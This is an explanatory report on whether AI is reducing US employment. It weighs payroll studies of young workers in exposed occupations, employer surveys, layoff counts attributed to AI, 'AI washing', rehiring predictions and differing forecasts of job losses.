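Low hiring alone isn't evidence that AI is reducing employment, because employers also hire less when fewer people quit. In October, job openings rose in some white-collar fields where AI can do many tasks, by 162,000 in finance and insurance and by 108,000 in professional and business services. But one month of openings doesn't prove much, and the overall hiring rate didn't change. To find an effect of AI, researchers have to compare jobs that are more exposed to it with jobs that are less exposed.

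### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known comparison uses payroll records from ADP, which runs payrolls for companies with over 26 million US workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month at companies that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' middle exposure score and measures how employment changed after November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

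| Workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| All ages, all occupations | about +6% |
| All ages, most exposed group | about +4% |
| Aged 22–25, all occupations | –2% |
| Aged 22–25, two most exposed groups | about –11% |
| Aged 22–25, three least exposed groups | about +10% |
| Aged 35–49, two most exposed groups | about +10% |

Young workers' employment in jobs exposed to AI is at 89% of its 2022 level. If it had kept pace with that of their peers, it would be at 110%, so the shortfall is 19% (89 ÷ 110 = 0.81). Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable shortfall, which counts against the explanation that demand fell for everything those occupations produce.

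The study's headline figure has risen with each edition, from 13% in August 2025 to 16% in November 2025 (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) and 19% now. This slightly exaggerates the trend, because the regression behind the two earlier figures adjusted for changes at each company, and the latest figure has no such adjustment. By the current measure, the shortfall grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% eleven months later.

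Nearly all of the divergence comes from hiring. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave or lose their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. If companies were firing these workers and replacing them with software, that rate would have risen. Base pay has hardly diverged, although the measure excludes bonuses and shares.

The researchers also used data on conversations with Claude to measure how people use AI in each occupation. They counted handing over a whole task as automation and working through it with the AI as complementary use. Employment growth among 22-to-25-year-olds was about 10% lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation, and the effect shrank steadily with age. Complementary use was associated with slightly faster growth for workers over 40. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since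 there is no obvious reason for a rise in interest rates to hurt jobs more where people hand whole tasks to a chatbot.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI may affect beginners most because it is good at what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures, which is most of what new graduates know. Experienced staff have also learned things on the job, such as how to handle a difficult client. Employment among young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on formal knowledge, but the difference is not statistically significant after controlling for education.

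### Do the results hold for the whole country?

The gap is much smaller in national data. In the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations fell behind their employment in the least exposed by 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, and the margin of error includes zero. The gap in the ADP data over the same period was 13.2 points.

In professional, information and financial services, the gap is similar in both sources, at 21 points in the survey and 23 in the ADP data. The sources differ on education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows exposed young workers pulling well ahead, though some of that comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its answers. It therefore seems likely that the decline is real in office industries but that the ADP figures overstate it for the country as a whole.

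The ADP sample has other limitations. Its companies are larger than average, and they grew by 6.3% while US payrolls grew by 3.1%, partly because the sample excludes companies that closed. About 30% of the records also lack a job title, and the researchers filled in many of these from the same worker's earlier or later records. Young people's employment in the most exposed group fell by 12% with the added titles and still fell by 8% without them, so a third of the measured drop depends on this step.

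Several other teams found no widespread decline in jobs exposed to AI, among them Gimbel and colleagues (2025) at the Budget Lab at Yale and Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) at the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite both studies and agree with them about overall employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so a sharp fall in their employment barely changes the total.

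Other 2026 studies they discuss have mixed results. Tucker, at the Census Bureau, used government employment records and found the same pattern by age and industry, with fewer young people entering work exposed to AI. Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed college-educated workers in California, which would be a change from the national pattern. However, Frank and colleagues found that exposed jobs were deteriorating before ChatGPT existed.

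### Rival explanations

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other possible causes by adding them to a regression that compares the occupations most and least exposed to AI. The regression uses companies that have been in the data since 2018.

| What the regression allows for | Gap for workers aged 22–25, in percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Exposure to AI alone | –17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | –17.8 |
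| Whether people can do the job remotely | –17.3 |
| How often job advertisements offer remote work | –15.2 |
| Share of workers with a college degree | –9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work advertisements and degrees together | –8.0 |

**Interest rates.** The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Rates look irrelevant in the table, but its measure of sensitivity to them comes from before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make or build things, so it may miss how the increases affected office work. Timing is better evidence against rates as the cause, because the gap kept widening after they had peaked and begun to fall. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept that rates affect employment overall but doubt that they explain the fall in entry-level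 hiring. The next few years may be harder to interpret, because the Fed raised rates again in September 2026 and Brown reports that investors and economists widely expect another increase in December.

**Over-hiring after the pandemic** may explain part of the fall in young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI. Relative to the least exposed jobs, their employment in these jobs rose by about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier rise, which took until late 2022. Over-hiring doesn't explain the other 17. However, the fall began two years before ChatGPT was released, and whatever started it may have continued.

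A tax change made programmers more expensive from 2022, when American companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid for it. If this were the main cause, the gap should shrink a lot when the analysis leaves out technology companies or computer occupations. It shrinks only slightly when the companies are left out and hardly changes when the occupations are.

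**Remote work and offshoring.** A company that has learned to manage people at home may find it easier to hire them abroad, and beginners learn less when their colleagues aren't around. Lambert and Schindler (2026), who used online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that remote work accounts for much of the apparent effect of AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues couldn't reproduce this with the ADP data. The two data sets seem to conflict, and nobody has settled which is right. Remote work doesn't explain the whole gap, which also appears among bank tellers, receptionists and others who can't easily work from home.

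**Education.** This is the most serious objection, because controlling for education halves the gap. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, and recent graduates may have learned less because they spent part of their education in the pandemic. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, controlling for education also removes part of AI's effect. Both could be true, so the gap related to AI might be anywhere from about 9 to 18 points, or smaller if other causes also matter.

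A general hiring freeze could also cause some of this damage, because graduates, who start work at 22 or later, depend on new hiring and mostly enter jobs exposed to AI. Rodgers and Kassens (2026) of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis think the ordinary business cycle explains young workers' difficulties. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that don't need a degree and among 18-to-21-year-olds.

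AI probably explains part of the gap, mainly because the decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks and has lasted so long. But Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen call their findings descriptive in a summary of their results, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), and say they can't yet tell how much of the gap AI has caused.

### Junior staff, developers and customer service

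Among the workers Forrester considers most under pressure, junior staff in occupations exposed to AI have clearly done worse than their older colleagues. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also report that employment fell substantially among early-career workers in software development and customer support.

That fits Gownder's view that AI threatens junior developers more than senior ones, but it isn't evidence that employers need fewer developers in total. Leaving out every computer occupation hardly changes the result, so it is not mainly due to software jobs. For a while after ChatGPT's release, young developers' pay grew somewhat faster than older developers', perhaps because companies had stopped hiring the lowest-paid young developers.

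Experience may protect office clerks less than it protects engineers. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, the gap between jobs more and less exposed to AI extends to people as old as 30. Forrester's 2023 edition forecast the heaviest losses in office and administrative work, so office workers deserve at least as much attention as developers.

### What employers report

AI has reduced headcount at fewer organizations than employers expected. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organization's headcount over the next year. A year later, 14% reported that it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change, according to McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026). Now 39% expect a reduction in the coming year, and 10% expect an increase.

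If employers are overestimating by as much as they did last time, about 17% will report cuts in 2027, which would still be an increase. These figures are shares of organizations worldwide, and a company that cut five positions counts as much as one that cut 5,000, so they can't be converted into a number of US jobs.

In a survey by the financial information company S&P Global, De Lima, Johnston and Malin found that the share of companies that had cut jobs because of AI in the past year was 5 percentage points higher than the share that had added them. In their previous report, the balance had been neutral to slightly in favor of companies adding jobs. The 5-point gap is a difference in the share of companies, not a 5% fall in employment.

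On average, companies expect a milder –2 points over the coming year, but expectations differ by company size. Small companies expect +3 points and medium-sized ones +2, while large companies expect –13, after –8 in the past year. A few large employers can cut more jobs than many small ones add. The roles companies reported cutting include administration, translation and customer service.

In a related S&P survey, only 24% of companies named lower headcount as an aim of their AI projects, compared with 59% that named more productive employees. Only 22% of projects were meant to eventually run without human involvement. One respondent, at a small American education business, said companies were using AI "where they would have recruited a young person". That is only an anecdote, but it matches the change in the ADP data.

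De Lima and colleagues also found that 994 companies in the S&P Global 1200, an index of large companies worldwide, had fewer employees in January 2026 than a year earlier. That is 83% of the index, far more than the share of employers who report cuts due to AI in any survey, so most of the decline must have had other causes.

### Why no layoff wave came in 2026

Goldman Sachs wrote in its 2027 outlook, published in November 2026, that 2026 had begun with fears of a wave of AI layoffs but the layoff rate had stayed historically low. Its economists expect another year of low hiring and low firing before AI has a larger effect.

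Their explanation is that employers automate mostly in bad times. Routine jobs, such as those of clerks and machine operators, shrank as a share of US employment in the early 1980s and again in the recessions of 2001, 2008 and 2020, and the share never recovered. While sales are growing, a company has little reason to go through a painful reorganization. In a slump it has to cut costs, and when customers return it may find it can manage with software and fewer people. Goldman expects the economy to grow by 2.4% in 2027 without a recession, so it doesn't expect the wave that year either.

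The history makes Goldman's theory plausible, but it is hard to test. If Goldman is right, employers wouldn't lay people off in a growing economy even if AI could already replace millions of them, so a lack of layoffs now doesn't show whether it can. Only a recession would show that, and even then it would take years to find out which jobs came back.

Skeptics think AI may never cause large-scale job losses. Lichtenberg cites the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who regard AI as a "normal technology". Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which AI shrinks the filling, the core task, while the bread around it grows because people have to supervise and check more. The political writer Richard Hanania adds that managers keep staff for reasons unrelated to output: they like having people to manage, want someone to share the blame when things go wrong, and feel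 bad about cutting jobs.

Hanania also points to a prediction by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 Amodei said that within one to five years, unemployment could reach 10% to 20% and AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs. A year and a half later, unemployment is 4.0% and falling, though the prediction has until 2030 to come true.

The skeptics explain well why employers haven't fired existing staff, but their argument is weaker on hiring. A manager who would hate to dismiss a loyal assistant can decide not to hire another without upsetting anyone, and the decline has appeared in entry-level hiring. A recession would also make it harder for managers to keep people they don't need. Goldman and its critics may both be right, at different points in the business cycle.

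### How the evidence compares with the forecast

If the job losses Forrester forecasts came at an even pace, AI and automation would eliminate about 2.1 million jobs a year. Payroll growth of 760,000 in the year to November can't be used to test this, because it measures jobs gained minus jobs lost, while the forecast apparently counts only jobs lost. The study of young workers allows a better comparison, at least for the half of the losses that Forrester attributes to generative AI.

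Suppose that people aged 22 to 25 held a full 10% of the country's 170 million jobs in 2022, and that 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, as in the ADP sample. Those groups would then have included 9.7 million young workers. If their employment had grown by 10% instead of falling by 11%, about 2 million more of them would have jobs in those groups now. That shortfall averages about 570,000 jobs a year since ChatGPT's release.

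This is a generous upper estimate. It attributes the whole gap to AI, although education alone may account for half, and it assumes that the ADP figures hold nationally, which the Census Bureau's survey contradicts. People who couldn't find exposed jobs may also have taken less exposed ones, which would widen the gap without a matching loss of jobs. Even 570,000 jobs a year is little more than half of the roughly one million that generative AI would eliminate each year if the forecast losses were spread evenly. The observed losses are therefore well below that pace, unless AI is also eliminating older workers' jobs in a way that these comparisons miss.

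Job losses were never likely to be the same every year. In its 2023 edition, Forrester evidently expected losses to generative AI to start small and accelerate. AI systems keep improving, companies need up to two years to build a working application, and a recession could bring many cuts at once. The table compares an even path to 5.17 million lost jobs with a hypothetical one on which losses double every year.

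| Year | Jobs lost to generative AI, even path | Jobs lost if losses double each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 1.03 million | 0.17 million |
| 2027 | 1.03 million | 0.33 million |
| 2028 | 1.03 million | 0.67 million |
| 2029 | 1.03 million | 1.33 million |
| 2030 | 1.03 million | 2.67 million |

If job losses double each year, more than half of them come in the final year. The 170,000 jobs lost in 2026 would be about a tenth of one month's layoffs, far too few to see in national statistics. The data for 2026 make it doubtful that losses will be spread evenly across the years, but they can't rule out the forecast.

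The forecast probably can't come true through reduced junior hiring alone, though. The 5.17 million job losses it attributes to generative AI would be more than half of all the exposed jobs that 22-to-25-year-olds held in 2022, even on the generous count above. The gap would have to spread to older workers, which could happen partly because people who aren't hired at 23 often still don't work in the occupation at 28. There may be early signs of this. Among workers aged 26 to 30, employment in the most exposed jobs has fallen 5 to 7 points behind the least exposed since 2022, depending on which companies the sample includes, but the smaller figure isn't statistically significant.

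## Are the layoffs that companies attribute to AI caused by AI?

Most layoffs that companies attribute to AI probably aren't caused by it, if "caused" means that an AI system was already doing the work when the employer cut the jobs. More often, the company expects AI to do the work later, needs money to pay for AI, or wants to cut costs anyway and uses AI as a convenient explanation.

AI washing means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons, usually to save money. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, uses the term for layoffs that companies might have made anyway, according to Tom's Hardware. Forrester defines it as attributing financially motivated cuts to "future AI implementation". That definition comes close to including companies that sincerely expect AI to take over the work soon, which may be mistaken but aren't using AI as an excuse. Outsiders can rarely tell a sincere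 expectation from an excuse, because the announcements look the same.

### What Forrester hears from its clients

Gownder bases his view on conversations with Forrester's clients. He writes on the company's blog that every week the firm hears some version of the same story: a chief executive has said the company will lay off 20% of its staff and replace them with AI, and the client wants to know how. Nine times out of ten, he says, the company has no mature, tested AI application for the work, and "they haven't even started" on one. He concludes that most of these layoffs are financially motivated and that "AI is just the scapegoat, at least today."

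Even if such a company starts at once, he expects the system to take 18 to 24 months, and somebody still has to do the work in the meantime. He told Visionary Marketing that some companies fire people "because of AI" and hire a team in India three weeks later because labor is cheaper there.

Analysts can learn things from weekly conversations with companies that no official survey asks about. But Forrester hasn't published how many clients it talked to, in which industries or over what period, so "nine out of ten" is an impression. Its clients are also an unusual group, because a company that already has a working system doesn't need to ask Forrester how to replace people with AI. The share of unprepared companies is therefore presumably lower among all companies announcing AI layoffs.

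Journalists have tended to omit this distinction. Visionary Marketing applies the figure to "nine out of ten companies announcing AI layoffs". IBTimes UK's *The 'Dirty Secret' Behind AI Layoffs* says Gownder's team spent months questioning companies that had announced such layoffs, which makes their work sound like a survey.

Gownder's conclusion also goes beyond his evidence. If a company has no working system, AI isn't doing the work yet, but the chief executive wasn't necessarily lying about the motive. Plenty of executives may have believed what they heard about AI.

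### What the Challenger figures count

The most quoted figures on AI layoffs come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago outplacement firm, which employers pay to help laid-off workers find new jobs. Each month it adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a separate reason since 2023.

The table's figures through 2025 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026). The 2026 totals come from Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, and the 2026 figures for AI come from Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026).

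| Period | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | AI's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 and 2024 | 1,483,035 | 16,989 | 1% |
| 2025 | 1,206,374 | 54,836 | 5% |
| January to October 2026 | 617,189 | 121,401 | 20% |
| November 2026 | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Companies attributed 71,825 job cuts to AI from 2023 through the end of 2025, and the total had reached 214,218 by the end of November 2026. The 142,393 cuts so far in 2026 are about a seventh of the roughly one million jobs that generative AI would eliminate each year if the losses Forrester forecasts were spread evenly over time.

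Challenger doesn't check whether the stated reasons are true. It also seems to count each cut under only one reason, because the cuts listed under the 28 reasons in its 2025 table add up exactly to the year's total. But companies can have several reasons for a cut. The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its recent cuts, and the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble named AI as one of several reasons.

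The same table shows how unreliable stated reasons can be. Employers attributed just 20 of their 1.2 million job cuts in 2025 to moving work abroad. Offshoring is unpopular with staff and politicians, and companies surely listed many more of these cuts under headings such as "restructuring" (133,611 cuts) and "cost-cutting" (81,392). If companies hide offshoring, they could also be exaggerating the role of AI, which makes them look modern.

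Challenger's count of job cuts attributed to AI swings too much from month to month to be a good measure of what AI can do. It was 21,490 in April, according to CBS News' *AI emerges as a top cause of layoffs* (2026), then 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements probably explain the 16-fold jump from October to November, since AI's ability to replace people didn't grow that much in a month. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, after Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Ohio, where the company is based, had 15,790 announced cuts that month, up from 1,380 a year earlier. If Procter & Gamble accounts for most of these, Challenger counted several years of planned cuts in one month.

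Some of the increase in 2026 may also be relabeling. Outside government, where cuts had been exceptionally high in 2025, employers announced about 22% fewer job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 than a year earlier. Cuts attributed to AI rose 160% over the same period. This would happen if companies now say "AI" where they used to say "restructuring", but it could also happen if AI was eliminating more jobs while other causes eased.

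The figures may also be too low. In 2025 Challenger put 20,219 cuts under "Technological Update (possibly AI)" and 21,918 under "No Reason Provided". If AI caused all of these cuts, the year's AI total would be 77% higher. Companies worried about upsetting staff or customers may prefer not to mention AI.

Challenger's total also covers only a small part of the job market. The 692,510 cuts announced through November equal about 4% of the layoffs and discharges that would occur in eleven months at October's rate. A small firm that replaces its bookkeeper with software doesn't announce it, and a large firm that stops filling vacancies may have nothing to announce. But the total also includes some cuts that never happen and some early retirements.

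The Challenger figures are best used as a record of the reasons large employers give for job cuts. In November, the companies citing AI were increasingly insurers and makers of consumer goods. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts for all reasons, their highest monthly total on record, above that of November 2008. The change in which companies cite AI is some evidence that AI is replacing work in more industries, or that more companies are using it as an excuse. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market analytics firm Lightcast, doesn't see evidence in the employment data that AI is replacing workers en masse.

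### Why executives say they cut jobs

Thomas Davenport, a professor who studies how companies use AI, and his colleague Laks Srinivasan asked 1,006 executives around the world about job cuts. Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy* quotes the main results:

| What the executives reported | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Low to moderate cuts in anticipation of AI | 39% |
| Large cuts in anticipation of AI | 21% |
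| Hiring fewer people in anticipation of future AI | 29% |
| Large cuts related to actual AI implementation | 2% |

According to Human Resources Director's *Employers warned against workforce cuts based on AI's potential*, Davenport and Srinivasan's report describes cuts made in anticipation of AI as thirty times as numerous as cuts made because of AI already in use. That ratio compares the 60% of executives who reported cuts of any size in anticipation of AI with the 2% who reported large cuts because of AI in use. Comparing only large cuts gives 21% to 2%, or about ten to one. Neither ratio measures the number of jobs cut, because the percentages are shares of executives.

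Ten to one is still a big difference, and it is close to Gownder's nine out of ten. If one in ten also applied to the 142,393 cuts employers have attributed to AI in 2026, about 14,000 would have been made because an AI system was already doing the work. That is a very rough estimate. Both sources date from around the start of the year, and AI agents have become much more capable since then.

In the same research, 45% of organizations reported getting a great deal of value from AI and another 45% a moderate amount, so the survey isn't evidence that AI was useless to these companies. AI can be valuable without replacing anyone, and Forrester expects this to be true for most of the jobs AI affects.

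The other surveys' results differ so much that they must depend heavily on the question asked. In McKinsey's survey, 14% of organizations reported lower headcount because of AI. Gartner (2026), a larger competitor of Forrester, estimated that just 1% of layoffs in the first half of 2025 resulted from AI making employees more productive. Yet MHL News' *Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI Will Rehire* reports that 20% of the 321 customer service leaders Gartner surveyed in October 2025 had reduced their number of agents because of AI. Both Gartner figures can be true because customer service is one of the easiest areas to automate, and a reduction can be small or come from not replacing people who leave.

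*AI isn't paying off in the way companies think* (Angelo, 2026) describes another Gartner study, in which 80% of the companies surveyed reported workforce reductions, but the cuts did not correlate with higher returns. A company that really had replaced staff with software should be earning higher returns, unless the software cost as much as the staff or did the job worse.

Executives have several reasons to mention AI even when it had little to do with a layoff. Investors may like it. CBS News reports that shares in the shoe company Allbirds rose by about 600% after it announced a move from footwear into AI. Chief executives also feel pressure to show progress with AI. In a Boston Consulting Group survey of 604 chief executives, half believed their jobs depended on getting AI right by 2026, according to Work Forward. Some executives tie layoffs to AI to frighten the remaining employees into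 using it. AI is also a more flattering explanation than weak sales or a wish to protect profit margins.

In a December 2025 survey by Resume.org, 59% of hiring managers said they emphasized AI in explaining layoffs because it "plays better with stakeholders" than financial constraints, according to People Managing People. Hiring managers may not know why their executives decided on a layoff, so the survey is better evidence of how companies explain layoffs than of what causes them.

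### Klarna, Salesforce and Procter & Gamble

Forrester's advice to employers suggests how to judge whether AI caused a particular layoff. According to IBTimes UK, a company that lays people off because of AI should already be using tested AI systems in its core work, not just in pilot projects. It should also have data showing that the systems save labor, a realistic timetable for expanding them, and a plan for the affected staff.

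**Klarna**, a Swedish payments company, said its customer service chatbot could do the work of 700 agents, and it reduced its workforce by 40%, according to Visionary Marketing. Klarna had also said it would stop hiring, so some of the reduction probably came from not replacing people who left. The chatbot did take over work, but chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski later acknowledged that automating so aggressively had led to "lower quality" service.

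Klarna then began recruiting human agents again in what it called an "Uber-type setup", which suggests flexible, on-demand work rather than a return of the old jobs. The company automated real work, misjudged how well the chatbot would do it, and gave part of it back to people, so this isn't a case of AI washing. The reversal was only partial, since hiring some agents is far from restoring 40% of a workforce.

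Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, attributed some of the company's layoffs to its own use of the AI products it sells to other companies. A seller of AI has a commercial reason to say this, and Work Forward suggests that for large technology companies "your workforce is the demo." But Salesforce is also much more likely than most employers to have a working system, and its commercial interest doesn't make the claim false. To test the claim, an outsider would need to know how many customer requests the software resolves without help, and whether contractors or staff abroad have taken on any of the rest.

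Forrester's *Is AI Coming For Your Team Next?* says that AI agents in the finance department of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) are already displacing workers. HPE's finance chief, Marie Myers, spoke of a leaner and faster company when she justified eliminating 2,500 jobs, or 5% of the workforce. Agents in one department can hardly account for all of those jobs, so even here AI is probably the cause of some cuts and part of the justification for others.

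**Procter & Gamble** is the large case from late 2026. It plans to cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply jobs by 2030 and intends to use automation to do it, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Most of the cuts lie ahead, so it is too early to tell whether the company will rehire anyone. But Gownder estimates that building and testing systems takes up to two years, and a plan of about four years leaves time to do that before workers leave. That makes it more credible than laying off 20% of staff immediately and then calling Forrester. The cuts may also depend as much on older kinds of automation as on generative AI, in which case they would belong largely in the half of Forrester's 10.4 million that it does not attribute to generative AI.

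### Will companies reverse half of these layoffs?

In *Predictions 2026*, published in autumn 2025 before the job forecast, Forrester expected companies to quietly reverse half of the layoffs they had attributed to AI, "with jobs returning offshore or at lower wages." Forrester changed this to "over half" in its January press release. Gartner has made two similar-sounding predictions, one in February about customer service (Gartner, 2026) and one in September about employees in general (Gartner, 2026).

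| Prediction | Who or what returns | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forrester, autumn 2025 | Half of AI-attributed layoffs | 2026 |
| Gartner, February 2026 | Half of companies that attributed customer service cuts to AI will rehire for similar work, under different job titles | 2027 |
| Gartner, September 2026 | 30% of the employees whom companies laid off and replaced with AI | 2029 |

The share of companies that rehire can be very different from the share of laid-off people who get their jobs back. Suppose one company lays off 1,000 people and rehires none, while two others lay off 50 each and rehire them all. Two-thirds of the companies have reversed their layoffs, but only 9% of the people have their jobs back. Gartner's two figures are compatible if, for example, half of companies rehire and each takes back 60% of the people it cut. Forrester expects the work to return at lower wages,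 while Gartner expects rehiring often to cost significantly more.

Forrester also reported that 55% of companies that cut staff in favor of automation regretted it, according to ITPro. That figure almost certainly comes from Orgvue's *55% of businesses admit wrong decisions in making employees redundant* (2025). Orgvue, which sells workforce-planning software, commissioned a survey of 1,163 senior leaders in February and March 2025. The leaders worked for organizations with at least 2,000 staff in the US, Canada, the UK and Ireland, or at least 500 in Australia, Hong Kong, Malaysia and Singapore.

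Of these leaders, 39% said they had made employees redundant as a result of deploying AI, and 55% of that group (about 250 people, or 21% of everyone surveyed) admitted making wrong decisions about the redundancies. A wrong decision might mean dismissing the wrong person, handling a dismissal badly or cutting too many jobs. It doesn't necessarily mean that the leader regretted using AI to cut staff or that the company hired anyone back. The survey supports the idea that companies act too hastily, but it gives no basis for predicting that half of the layoffs will be reversed.

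There is little evidence on actual rehiring. Human Resources Director reports that in research by Careerminds, another outplacement firm, nearly a third of employers had rehired for 25% to 50% of the roles they cut, and 35.6% had rehired for more than half. Some leaders said their AI tools had needed more human insight than they expected. If the remaining third or so rehired for less than a quarter of the roles, the average employer refilled between 26% and 60%. Forrester's "half" is toward the upper end of that range.

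Far fewer of the laid-off workers themselves return. According to Human Resources Director's *When AI redundancies backfire*, the workforce analytics company Visier found that employers had rehired 5.3% of terminated employees. This figure seems to cover terminations in general, so it doesn't directly test Forrester's prediction. The figure and the prediction could both be accurate if employers refill many of the roles with other people, perhaps abroad or at lower pay.

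The same article reports that Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a voice bot to answer calls, cut 45 jobs, and then reversed the cuts. Less public reversals are harder to count, so Forrester's word "quietly" makes its prediction almost impossible to refute. As of December 2026, the evidence suggests that rehiring is common, but nobody has shown that it amounts to half of the jobs cut.

If an American company attributes 100 layoffs to AI but then hires 100 people in India to do the same work, the US has lost 100 jobs, but AI hasn't replaced anyone. Those jobs shouldn't count toward the 10.4 million that Forrester forecasts.

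### Cuts to pay for AI, and cuts made too early

A layoff can be due to AI even if no AI system takes over the work. Meta has moved to cut about 8,000 jobs while spending heavily on AI infrastructure, according to IBTimes UK. If a company cuts jobs to pay for chips and data centers, those jobs might have survived without the AI boom. Andy Challenger, chief revenue officer of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, said in a statement quoted by CBS News that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, it is replacing "the money for those roles".

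Counts of AI layoffs are much higher when they include cuts made to fund investment in AI or to respond to market disruption by AI. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks layoffs at technology companies, counts both, as well as direct replacement. It attributes more than 97,000 of about 127,000 layoffs in 2026 to AI, or roughly three-quarters, according to TechTarget (2026). TechTarget doubts that replacement is the real reason for all of them. Layoffs.fyi's broad definition is reasonable for measuring how the AI boom affects technology workers, but not for measuring how much of their work AI can do.

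Layoffs made before an AI system works still harm the people who lose their jobs, and colleagues may have to do the extra work until the software is ready. Some evidence suggests that such layoffs hurt companies too. A researcher writing in Fortune (2026) describes a study of millions of employees' job reviews, thousands of corporate financial reports and hundreds of AI investments and layoff announcements. The researchers found that layoffs made in the name of AI damaged employees' attitudes toward it, which are among the strongest predictors of whether a company gets more productive with AI. They concluded that these layoffs cancel out the productivity gains companies expect.

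AI will still end up replacing some of the workers who were laid off early. If a company dismisses 100 people in January 2026 and has a system that can do their work by the end of 2027, those jobs will then count as lost to AI under Forrester's definition, however premature the layoff was. A company may also find that it can manage without some of the work, in which case neither AI nor anyone else replaces the people who did it. Gownder's qualification "at least today" therefore matters, because the layoffs he attributes to finances in January 2026 could include some of the jobs he expects AI to have taken by 2030.

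## Why do other forecasts of AI job losses differ?

Forecasts of AI job losses differ mostly because forecasters count different things, over different periods and in different parts of the world. Once these differences are adjusted for, Goldman Sachs expects somewhat more job losses from generative AI than Forrester does, while Gartner expects far fewer.

Goldman Sachs economist Joseph Briggs estimates that AI could displace up to 9% of workers (Lichtenberg, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*, 2026). Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues at the McKinsey Global Institute estimate in *Workforce in motion* (2026) that about 11 million Americans may have to change occupation. Gartner expects AI to eliminate 8.9 million jobs and create 10.6 million (DIGIT, *AI will create more jobs than it destroys, says Gartner*, 2026).

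The table also includes two forecasts by individuals. Dario Amodei warned in 2025 about entry-level white-collar jobs, and Tilo (2026) presents his warning alongside Gartner's figures in *AI to create more jobs than it eliminates by 2030*. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu gave his forecast in June 2026 on the Goldman Sachs podcast *How will AI impact the labor market*.

| Forecaster and date | Region | Period | What the forecaster counts | Gross or net | Technologies |
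| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forrester, December 2025 | US | 2025–2030 | 10.4 million jobs lost (6.1%) | Apparently gross | AI, robots and office software |
| Goldman Sachs, October 2026 | US | About ten years | Up to 9% of workers displaced (about 15 million) | Gross | Generative AI |
| McKinsey, September 2026 | US | To 2035 | 11 million workers changing occupation (range 6–16 million) | Net within each occupation | AI and other automation, plus wider economic trends |
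| Gartner, November 2026 | World | To 2030 | 8.9 million jobs lost, 10.6 million created | Both | AI |
| Amodei, 2025 | US | One to five years | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs lost, unemployment of 10–20% | Unclear for jobs | AI |
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | US | Five years | A fall in jobs of "less than two to four percent" | Net | AI |

McKinsey's range reflects different assumptions about adoption and demand, not probabilities, so readers can't use it to judge how likely a result above 16 million is. Acemoglu doesn't attach odds to his figure either, and he calls it "very, very difficult" to predict anything in this area with certainty.

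### From productivity to displaced workers

Briggs doesn't build his estimate from a list of tasks, as Forrester does. He starts with Goldman's forecast that AI will raise productivity by 15% once companies have fully adopted it, then asks how many workers earlier technologies displaced for each point of productivity. According to 赵, in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰*, a Chinese account of his October note, each 1% gain raised the share of workers leaving or losing jobs by a cumulative 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. It also lowered hiring by about 0.2 points. Multiplying by 15 gives

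15 × 0.6 = 9% of workers displaced, and 15 × 0.2 = 3% from slower hiring.

The 9% is therefore the top of the range, which is why Briggs says "up to". The lower ratio of 0.5 gives 7.5%, or about 12.5 million people. Miami Herald's *Goldman Sachs sends strong wake-up call to Americans on AI job impact* explains the 15 million figure with a ratio of "about half a percentage point", which is slightly too low to produce that figure.

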